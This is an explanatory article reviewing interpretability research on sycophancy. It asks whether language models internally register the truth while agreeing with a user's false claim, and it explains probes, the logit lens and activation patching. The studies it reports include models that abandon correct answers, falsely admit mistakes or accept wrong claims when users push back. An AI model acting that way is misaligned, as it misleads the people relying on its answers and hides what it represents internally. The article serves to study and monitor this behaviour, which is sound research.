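# Internal evidence that language models represent the truth while stating falsehoods

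## What it means for a model to know one thing and say another

A language model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong because the user has voiced a mistaken opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* with a multiple-choice science question whose correct answer is D, Helium. The model picks D under a plain prompt, but picks B, Hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The user has given no argument or evidence, and the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) are the same both times.

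Researchers want to know whether, on the second occasion, the model still represents Hydrogen as wrong but outputs it anyway, or never retrieves Helium at all. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) points out that the answer matters in practice. If a signal meaning "this is wrong" exists inside the model while it agrees, a monitor might be able to read it. If there is no such signal, the problem is a lack of competence, which only better training will fix.

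### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and produces its reply one token at a time. For each token, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds that update to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

Attention heads move information from one position to another, while the rest of a layer works on one position at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) used in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. In the Helium question, the four options appear earlier in the prompt, and the model predicts its answer from the last position. At least one head must move information about an option to that position before the model can name it.

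After the final layer, the model turns the last vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*l*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*l*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *l* stands for the logit. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if the logit for "D" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", D is about 7.4 times as probable as B, since exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Researchers can also examine the vectors before the last layer by training classifiers on them, by reading the output early, or by copying values from one run into another.

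Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example replies followed by learning from preferences. In the common version of preference learning, people or other models compare pairs of replies, a separate preference model learns to predict which reply they favour, and the assistant learns to write replies that this model scores highly.

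### Sycophancy and its measurement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or wants, and it matters here when agreement replaces a correct answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that the word traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, and so presupposes a human agent with a motive. Some definitions in the AI literature still imply a motive, such as "seeking approval". The definition used here describes only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model is insincere.

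In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the first systematic measurements on commercial assistants, testing five from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with LLaMA 2 dropping the most. In another test, the user responded to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India when challenged. The assistants also went along with misattributed poems. One identified John Donne as the author of his "Song" when asked directly, but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user credited her.

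Sharma and colleagues traced part of this sycophancy to the preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, although people also tended to prefer truthful replies. Optimising replies harder against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so preference training is at most a contributing cause.

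Current models vary widely in how often they reject correct work when pressed to do so. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., October 2026) gave thirteen models 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in bridges and roofs. Each model first tried to solve the problems itself. It then saw a student's correct solution with a message insisting that the solution was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed. Among problems a model had solved on its own, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work in 1.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5%, and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. Being good at the problems did not guarantee that a model would resist the pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of them, second only to GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The experiment did not test how models respond when a student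 asks neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general readiness to find fault.

### When a model counts as knowing the answer

Most studies count a model as knowing an answer if it answers correctly in a neutral prompt, one with no opinion or other push in it. They then ask the same question in a pressured prompt, which adds a stated opinion, an instruction or some other push towards a false answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), for example, take high accuracy on plain questions as evidence that models "know" in *When Truth Is Overridden*. When the prompt added only a wrong opinion, seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with it on 63.7% of questions on average. That rate includes questions the models would have missed anyway, so it overstates how often an opinion displaced a correct answer.

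Later work applies the test question by question. Chen and colleagues begin with 2,476 questions and keep only those a model answers correctly under the plain prompt. They then swap the letter of the correct option with that of each wrong option, then do the same with the texts, and keep a question only if the model chooses the correct content every time. This removes questions on which the model has memorised a letter or favours a position. Finally, they keep only the questions on which a stated opinion leads the model to a wrong answer.

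Even so, the test gives a yes or no where the underlying quantity is a matter of degree. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure that quantity directly. Let *a* be the model's own answer to the bare question and *x* the wrong option that the user names. The model's initial lead is

gap₀ = log *p*₀(*a*) − log *p*₀(*x*),

where *p*₀ is the probability under the neutral prompt. The push is the amount by which the user's sentence shrinks this lead, and the answer can flip to *x* only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose a suggestion takes 2 logits off the lead. A model that led by 1 now gives the wrong answer, and one that led by 6 keeps the right one, though the suggestion moved both equally. Both had passed the neutral test. In the models that Yao and colleagues examined, post-training multiplied the typical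 lead of the model's answer over its runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty, with far smaller changes in accuracy. A low rate of changed answers can therefore mean that a model gives little weight to the user, or just that it started out very sure.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) sampled commercial models' verdicts on 240 short moral scenarios, 21 times per scenario for each model. They then measured how often a user's contrary opinion changed the verdict, beyond the changes that occurred without that opinion. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was about 92 percentage points on the ten scenarios where its own verdicts were most divided, and 17.5 points on those where all 21 agreed. Huang and Zhang do not treat the scenarios' consensus labels as the truth, so these figures measure changed verdicts, not lost correct answers. They do show that a model that gives a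 single correct reply under a neutral prompt may be anywhere from nearly indifferent to nearly certain. Even 21 identical replies are compatible with a 13% chance of the other verdict.

Even a finer measure of confidence would not show what the model represents while it gives the false answer, because the neutral test measures a different run. The two runs use the same weights, but the vectors that led to "Helium" in the first are gone by the second, where the user's opinion is part of the input and can affect the computation before any answer forms. The neutral test therefore shows that the weights can produce "Helium" from this question, but not that anything in the pressured run represents Helium, or marks Hydrogen as wrong, when the model outputs "Hydrogen". When the user objects only after the model has answered, the first answer is still in the transcript as text, but whether the model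 uses it is again a question about the computation inside the run.

### Four accounts of the false answer

On the **override** account, the model registers that the user's claim is false, but later processing produces agreement anyway. Pandey calls this "registered-but-overridden" and contrasts it with "blind agreement", in which a model that has learned to please does not distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. If the override account is right, then when a user says they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model should contain a signal that separates false user claims from true ones. The same signal should appear when the model evaluates the sentence about Sydney without a user involved, and disabling whatever produces the agreement should lead the model to correct the user. The account does not require the model to represent Canberra as the right answer, only to register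 that Sydney is wrong, and evidence for either does not establish the other. Wang and colleagues also write of an override, but they mean that the user's opinion displaces learned knowledge, which can happen without the model registering an error.

**Redirected retrieval.** Chen and colleagues describe a process in which the opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, rather than overriding a finished answer. Information about the opinion reaches the last position of the prompt early, and the model then retrieves Hydrogen where it would otherwise have retrieved Helium. If this account is right, that information should arrive several layers before any answer is ready for output. Helium should not take a clear lead at the last position in any layer, and the heads that retrieve the correct option under a neutral prompt should now retrieve the wrong one. Blocking the heads that carry the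 opinion should make the model retrieve Helium again. Information about the correct option could still remain, unused, at that option's own position in the prompt, so finding it somewhere in the network would not refute this account.

**Changed belief.** Models revise their answers when a prompt contains new information, and usually they should, because a document may correct an outdated fact. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that models defer to a user's false claim through the same process, by giving an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. If so, the false answer would be sincere, at least in the limited sense that nothing inside the model contradicts it. Any internal pattern that marks statements as true should now mark the user's claim as true. The shift should be larger when the source seems more reliable, whoever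 the source is, and it should persist when the model has been told that the user will never see the answer. Damaging the components that produce the deference should also make the model worse at accepting good corrections.

Training may simply have linked a cue to an output. A phrase such as "Are you sure?" would then trigger a retraction without the model representing the retraction as false or reassessing the question. Yao and colleagues report roughly this pattern. They compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up a stated answer after a bare objection was largely absent from the base models they could test in conversation, but present in every post-trained model. When the objection named an alternative, several post-trained models abandoned their firmest answers about as often as their least firm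 ones.

The wording of a question can change how often a model agrees, even when it adds no information. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to confirm personal choices such as a cat's name. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 percentage points more agreement on average than the same sentence ending in "right?". Such choices have no correct answer, so nobody was misled, and Parikh notes that the experiment cannot distinguish a learned response to surface cues from a judgement that happens to follow the wording. If a learned response also causes factual errors, the model's internal processing should be much the same whether the user's claim is true or false. The effect should also depend more on phrasing than on evidence, and it should appear at an identifiable stage of training.

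Some of these accounts can be true together. Redirected retrieval describes a route through the network, and a changed belief or a trained response could work through the same route. Under all three, the correct answer might never be the leading answer at any layer, so a layer-by-layer record of the leading answer cannot distinguish them. Only the override account requires a signal of error during the pressured run itself. Different kinds of pressure may also work differently, since the user gives the model an answer to retrieve only by naming one, not by merely objecting.

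## How researchers read a model's internal answer

When a model answers under pressure, it produces a vector at each layer and token position. Researchers can read these vectors with linear probes and the logit lens without changing the computation. They can also use activation patching and ablation to change the vectors and measure the effect on the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose browser tool *PatchLens* lets non-experts try some of these methods, write that observation shows what a model represents, while intervention shows what it uses.

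### Linear probes

Building a probe starts with statements that a researcher has labelled true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". The model reads each one, and the researcher saves the vector *x* at a chosen layer and position, often the last word or the full stop. The probe itself is a direction *θ*, a list of numbers as long as *x*. To score a new statement, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

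*p*(true) = σ(*θ*·*x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

There are two common ways to find *θ*. The difference-of-means method takes the average vector of the true statements and subtracts the average vector of the false ones:

*θ* = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Logistic regression searches for the *θ* and *b* that give the training labels the highest probability.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* with a hypothetical case, illustrated here with simple numbers. Suppose a vector has only two entries, and truth sets the first to +1 or −1. An unrelated feature, such as sentence length, adds some amount *t* to both entries. True statements then have the vector (1 + *t*, *t*) and false ones (−1 + *t*, *t*). If *t* has the same average in both groups, it drops out of the difference of means, which points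 along (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves the vector. But a probe along that direction makes mistakes, because a false statement with a large *t* looks true. When *t* varies widely, logistic regression settles on the direction (1, −1), which classifies every statement correctly because the two *t*'s cancel. Logistic regression is the better classifier in this case, but the difference of means more accurately captures how the model represents truth in the vector.

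The vectors in even a small language model have thousands of entries, so a probe can fit its training statements by accident. Researchers therefore test it on statements it has not seen. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) divide their data into five parts and test on each in turn after training on the other four. In a harder test, researchers train the probe on one topic or sentence form and apply it to another.

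Many studies report the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If a probe scores two true statements at 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones at 0.7 and 0.6, its AUROC is 1 because every true statement outranks every false one. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels all four as true and is right only half the time. A high AUROC means the probe separates the two groups, but a monitor built on the probe would still need a suitable cut-off.

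### The early truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that needed no labels, because people will not always know which answers are right. They relied on the logic of truth instead. For each yes–no question they wrote one text that answered "Yes" (*x*⁺) and another that answered "No" (*x*⁻). They subtracted the average vector of each group, so that the probe could not simply pick up the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Then they trained a linear probe to minimise

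[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. It would also be zero if every probability were 0.5, so the right-hand term penalises pairs close to 0.5. It is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

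Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. A probe on the part of the network that reads the question remained accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after). UnifiedQA may have held the right answer while giving the wrong one, but correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the errors. The accuracy of a probe on the part of the network that writes the answer fell almost as much as the model's, from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test lying, and they say their method requires a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent pattern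 left after the subtraction is not guaranteed to be knowledge.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a reason to expect a truth signal. Tracking falsehood helps a model predict text, because a false sentence changes what is likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a remark about old misconceptions becomes more probable. The model can still produce a false sentence, because it writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few true ways to finish the sentence.

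Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, trained the classifier on five and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, while asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%. To check whether the network was memorising its training data, they retrained it with shuffled labels. Accuracy on the training statements dropped from 86.4% to 62.5%, which suggests that the classifier had mostly found a real pattern.

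The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. At the best layer, its accuracy was 64%, although its AUROC was 0.76. Fewer than half of the sentences were true, but the classifier labelled about 70% of them as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a new cut-off of about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Although the paper's title refers to lying, nothing in these experiments gave OPT a reason to lie. It was freely continuing a true statement, so its false sentences were ordinary mistakes. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the same method to multiple-choice questions, using whichever layer gives the highest AUROC on held-out data.

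A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect plausible wording, so Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to tell the two apart. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet "France" is the country to which LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Across such negated sentences, true statements tended to be less probable than false ones (a correlation of −0.63), and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. These probes therefore detect something other than topic or plausibility alone, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it could be something like "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial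 statements. Later studies found that truth probes fail in some settings, including sycophancy.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens requires no labels and no training, because it borrows the model's own output step. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*. That step normalises the last vector and multiplies it by a matrix *W*ᵤ to give the logits. The lens does the same with the vector *h*ₗ after an intermediate layer *l*:

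LogitLens(*h*ₗ) = LayerNorm[*h*ₗ] *W*ᵤ.

Each later layer only adds an update to the vector, so this amounts to setting all the remaining updates to zero. The method works because layers that add to a vector tend to keep it in a format that the output step can use, whereas layers that rewrote it completely might not.

Applying the lens to each layer shows which token scores highest there. For the phrase "model with 175", GPT-2's top token was "million" in the intermediate layers and a comma in the last ones. For multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues compare only the logits of the four answer letters, so each letter has a probability of 0.25 at a layer where all four score equally. A clear lead for D at layer 18 means the model would answer D if the output step came directly after that layer.

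A weak reading tells us much less, because the lens detects only information that is already in the form of a next-token prediction. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 read a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma" and correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word, at that position or an earlier one, in a form that the lens could not show. The lens would also miss a signal meaning "the user prefers B" or "this claim is false", because neither is a candidate for the next word. The model may therefore hold information about Helium even if Helium never ranks first in a pressured run.

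Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the lens reading of a vector differs from the vector's effect on the model's answer. They applied the lens to the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But when they copied that vector into a prompt asking which city the Colosseum is in, the model answered "Paris".

The lens can also distort what it does show. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of two models, the leading token was often just the word the model had read last. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured certain words almost to the end of the network, whatever the model finally predicted. One cause is that the same feature can have a different format in different layers. Their tuned lens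 learns a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix *A*ₗ and a vector *b*ₗ, and applies it before the output step:

TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = LogitLens(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ).

Belrose and colleagues chose *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens removed most of the distortion and predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family they tested. However, it is trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output is true. In a run that ends in "Hydrogen", a lens that did this perfectly would show Hydrogen at every layer. The tuned lens can reveal a coming answer earlier than the logit lens, but they did not design it to recover a correct answer that the model is about to withhold.

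### Activation patching and ablation

To find out whether a vector matters, researchers replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure, which works like this for the Helium question:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the pressured prompt, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.
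3. Let the later layers continue from the altered vector, and record the logits for D and B.
4. Repeat for every layer of interest, or for single attention heads.

A common score for the outcome is the normalised logit difference. Let Δ be the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for the answer the user named. The score is

(Δ_patched − Δ_pressured) / (Δ_neutral − Δ_pressured).

Suppose Δ is 3 in the neutral run, −2 in the pressured run and 1 after patching. The score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch closed 60% of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the neutral result. Helium becomes more probable than Hydrogen once Δ rises above 0, which here corresponds to a score of 0.4. At 0.6, Helium is about 2.7 times as probable as Hydrogen, compared with about 20 times in the neutral run. The score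 does not show whether the patch raised the logit for Helium or lowered the one for Hydrogen.

The meaning of the score depends on where the patch is applied, because a vector from late in the neutral run already reflects the computations of all the layers before it. Overwriting the last vector of the final layer must give a score of 1, since the output depends on nothing else. The useful observation is therefore how early the score begins to rise.

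Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, copying vectors from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" reveals where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence reveals where it handles the language. Patching will miss a component that produces the same output in both runs, even if the answer depends on it. The results may therefore not hold for kinds of prompt that the researchers did not compare.

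The direction of copying also matters. Copying vectors from the neutral run into the pressured one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the correct answer, while copying the other way tests whether the original vectors were necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can deliver the correct answer alone, restoring one in the pressured run brings the answer back, so each looks important. Corrupting one in the neutral run changes nothing, because the other still works, so each looks irrelevant. If the model needs both heads, the pattern is reversed.

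Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablation removes everything the component carried, whereas patching substitutes the contribution from a matching run and so changes only what differs between the two prompts. If a model stops agreeing with users after a researcher ablates some heads, those heads may have carried the user's opinion, or the ablation may just have damaged the model. Accuracy on neutral prompts should hardly fall in the first case, so measuring it helps to tell the two apart.

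Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers disable certain heads, others that are normally idle take over part of the task. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributed 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6.

### Decodable, used, and treated as true

Researchers make three levels of claim about a model's internal answer. The weakest is that some information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's vectors on examples that were not used to train the probe. A stronger claim is that the information affects the output, and showing this requires an intervention. The strongest is that the model treats the information as true. If it does, changing the information should alter the model's behaviour wherever the truth of the statement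 matters, including cases where the truth differs from what is plausible, what most people believe or what the user wants.

A probe can detect false claims perfectly by reading a signal that plays no part in the language model's answer, as a toy model shows. Suppose a vector has two entries, *u* and *v*. The entry *u* is 1 if the user has endorsed Hydrogen and 0 if not, while *v* is −1 if the user's claim is false and +1 if it is true. Suppose also that the later layers compute Helium's lead over Hydrogen as 3 − 5*u*, so the lead is 3 without the endorsement and −2 with it, as in the example above. A probe that reads *v* will detect every false claim, but changing *v* from −1 to +1 leaves the lead at −2, because no later layer uses that entry. Changing *u* to 0 returns the lead to 3 and makes Helium the answer again.

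Real models show a milder version of this gap. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the model's vectors while it read false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far this moved the model towards labelling the statements TRUE, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much confidence as for true statements. The logistic-regression and difference-of-means probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in LLaMA-2-13B the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77. In LLaMA-2-70B the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

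The same experiment shows why an effect on the output does not establish that the model treats a signal as true. A difference-of-means direction taken from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B, although it was a poor guide to truth across the datasets. The true Spanish statements were nearly always the more probable ones, so the intervention may have made false statements seem plausible rather than true. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the result.

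Ying and colleagues identified directions that separated true from false in all the domains they had used for training. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the most general one slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along directions specific to one domain slightly strengthened it on average. They suggest that a general direction may be a combination of narrower ones that a probe can read but the model does not use. In that case, it would still be useful to a monitor, which only has to read the signal.

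## How the preferred answer changes from layer to layer under a user's wrong opinion

Wang and colleagues measured how a user's wrong opinion affects the preferred answer at each layer of two small models. Once the user has stated an opinion, the correct answer never gains much of a lead at any layer. They conclude that sycophancy comes from "a structural override of learned knowledge in deeper layers", which suggests that a model first settles on the correct answer and later abandons it, but their measurements don't show this. Other researchers have found models that prefer the correct answer at earlier layers and a wrong one at later layers, but mostly under other kinds of pressure.

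### The Decision Score

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. In the pressured version, a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" came before the question and named one of the three wrong options at random. The model had to reply with a single letter. On average, the seven models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Three of the models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are base models, so preference training cannot explain why they agreed with the user.

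To find out when the preference forms, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At every layer they read the logits of the four letters and rescaled them into a Decision Score:

DS(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − *l*_min) / (*l*_max − *l*_min + ε).

Here *l*ₓ is the logit of option *x*, and *l*_min and *l*_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when all four are equal. Suppose the logits at some layer in the Helium question are 1 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D. Hydrogen (B) then scores (5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1, and Helium (D) scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75.

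The rescaling makes layers comparable but discards the size of the lead. Logits of 1.01, 1.05, 1.02 and 1.04 give the same scores, although Hydrogen is then only 1% more probable than Helium instead of 2.7 times as probable. A gap between two scores therefore shows which option is ahead, but not how much more probable it is.

In Llama, the correct answer and the user's answer have similar scores through the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion in the prompt. The scores diverge around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer's score rises without the opinion, but with it, the score of the user's answer rises instead and dominates from about layer 19. In Qwen, the shift comes at about layer 22.

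### A difference between runs and a reversal within one

The Llama result is a difference between two runs. An override would ordinarily mean a reversal within one run, with Helium ahead in the middle layers and Hydrogen ahead at the end. The table illustrates the distinction with invented numbers for Helium's logit lead over Hydrogen.

| Layer | Neutral run | Pressured run without an early lead | Pressured run with a reversal |
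|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| 26 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

In both pressured runs, the lead ends 5 logits below its value in the neutral run, and the model answers Hydrogen. Only the right-hand column has a layer at which the model would have answered Helium if it had stopped there. Comparing the final layers of a neutral and a pressured run cannot distinguish the two patterns, so a researcher has to follow the lead through the layers of the pressured run alone.

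The curves for Llama resemble the column without an early lead. Wang and colleagues write that under a stated opinion the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", and that the opinion prevents it from forming one. This fits the redirected-retrieval account better than the override account, because the model in the pressured run does not first form a strong preference for the correct answer and then override it.

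Averages could still hide a minority of questions on which the correct answer ranked first in earlier layers and was later overtaken. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using only questions on which the user's opinion changed a correct answer. In their logit-lens curves, all four options stay flat until layer 16. After that, the correct answer rises sharply in the neutral run, while the user's answer does so in the run that includes the opinion. They note that the logit lens alone cannot show where the opinion enters the computation, and they trace that entry point to particular attention heads.

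Pandey reports an apparent reversal in two of three models, but the measure again compares separate runs. For 200 pairs of prompts per model, Pandey averaged the correct answer's lead in runs where the model resisted the user and subtracted its average lead in runs where the model gave in. In Gemma-2-2B this difference peaked at 20.1 about 73% of the way through the network and then shrank. In Mistral-7B it peaked at 6.6 at 94% depth, and in Llama-3.1-70B it rose steadily to about 1.9. Pandey interprets a peak followed by a decline as a sign that the model computes the correct answer and overrides it late. But the difference would also be 20 if the correct answer led by 12 when the model resisted and trailed by 8 when it gave in, and in that case the runs that ended in agreement never favoured the truth.

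### Patching at the end of the network

Wang and colleagues describe a second stage, in which a deeper change in the model's representations follows the change in preference. Their evidence is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They computed it at each layer between the logit-lens outputs of the neutral run (*P*) and the pressured run (*Q*):

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) log[*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)].

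The KL divergence stays close to zero through the early and middle layers and rises sharply only near the end, after the Decision Scores have separated. But both measures come from the same logits, and the KL divergence is small whenever the probabilities are nearly even. With only two options, if Helium has a probability of 0.52 in the neutral run and 0.48 in the pressured one, the divergence is 0.003. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.76. The preferred answer switches in both cases. The late rise may therefore mean only that probabilities become more extreme towards the output, not that a separate stage begins.

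The patching experiment used the layer where this divergence peaks. For Llama, the paper puts the peak at about layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in its description of the patching. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer if counting starts at 1. Qwen was patched at layer 27, which is the last of its 28 layers if counting starts at 0 and the second to last if it starts at 1.

Copying vectors from the neutral run into the pressured run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. Swapping the two runs' final answers would have had much the same effect. When users also described their expertise, Llama agreed with them on 46% to 49% of questions, so 47% looks like a complete transfer. If the 36% means percentage points, a drop from 47% would leave 11%. A model would reach about 11% by chance if it got a third of the questions wrong and chose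 the user's option in a third of those cases.

Patching at the end of the network has to work this way, so the result does not show where the change begins. To find out, the researchers would have had to patch the earlier layers as well.

### Late layers that replaced a correct answer

The idea of a late override has a precedent in an experiment that involved no user. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short classification tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, after up to 40 worked examples. In one condition, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way; for example, all positive texts might be labeled "negative". With 40 such examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correctly labeled ones.

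They then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. In GPT-J, correct and wrong examples produced similar accuracy until layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Averaged over 14 datasets, reading the answer after layer 16 gave 47.7% accuracy with wrong examples, compared with 37.4% for the full model. Both figures come from the same runs, so on at least 10% of questions, after adjusting for its general bias towards certain labels, the model favoured the right label after layer 16 and a wrong one at the end. The gain was smaller in GPT2-XL, from 42.0% to 44.6%, and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX. In Llama 2 7B, layer 19 was more accurate than the full model on all 14 datasets.

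Halawi and colleagues also found part of the cause. Certain late attention heads attend to earlier examples similar to the current one and copy their labels. The researchers used a toy task to identify five of these heads in GPT-J, then disabled them on the real tasks. This closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correct examples and its accuracy with wrong ones, and did little harm when the examples were correct.

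These results show that late layers can replace a correct preference with a false one. But 40 consistent examples amount to an instruction to relabel, and a model that follows them is arguably doing its task. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" in one dataset with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but the middle layers no longer beat chance. The early preference for the correct answer therefore depended on the labels' ordinary meaning, which the wrong examples contradicted.

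A closer parallel to a user's false claim comes from models that take both images and text. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, showed models an image together with a text that contradicted it, such as a red car and a sentence calling the car blue. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials when the text matched the image. At each layer they computed

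log[*P*(red) / *P*(blue)],

which is positive when the model favours what the image shows. In the runs of LLaVA-1.6-7B that ended in the text's answer, the average was positive through the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. Here the comparison is between layers of the same runs.

Li and colleagues also located the layer in each run at which the output probabilities changed most abruptly. After that layer, the balance moved towards the text in 85% of the failures, and moved towards the image or held steady in 89% of the runs that resisted the text. The balance can move towards the text even when it already favours it, so the 85% can include failures in which the correct answer had not been ahead.

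The intervention gives better evidence that the earlier answers were usable. When the most probable word at the layer of abrupt change had lost most of its probability by the final layer, the intervention mixed the earlier layer's logits into the output. The weight was the word's earlier probability multiplied by the proportion it had lost. A word that fell from 0.8 to 0.08 had lost 90%, so the earlier layer received a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This needed no training or outside information, and it raised accuracy on conflicting inputs by up to 9.4 percentage points across five models.

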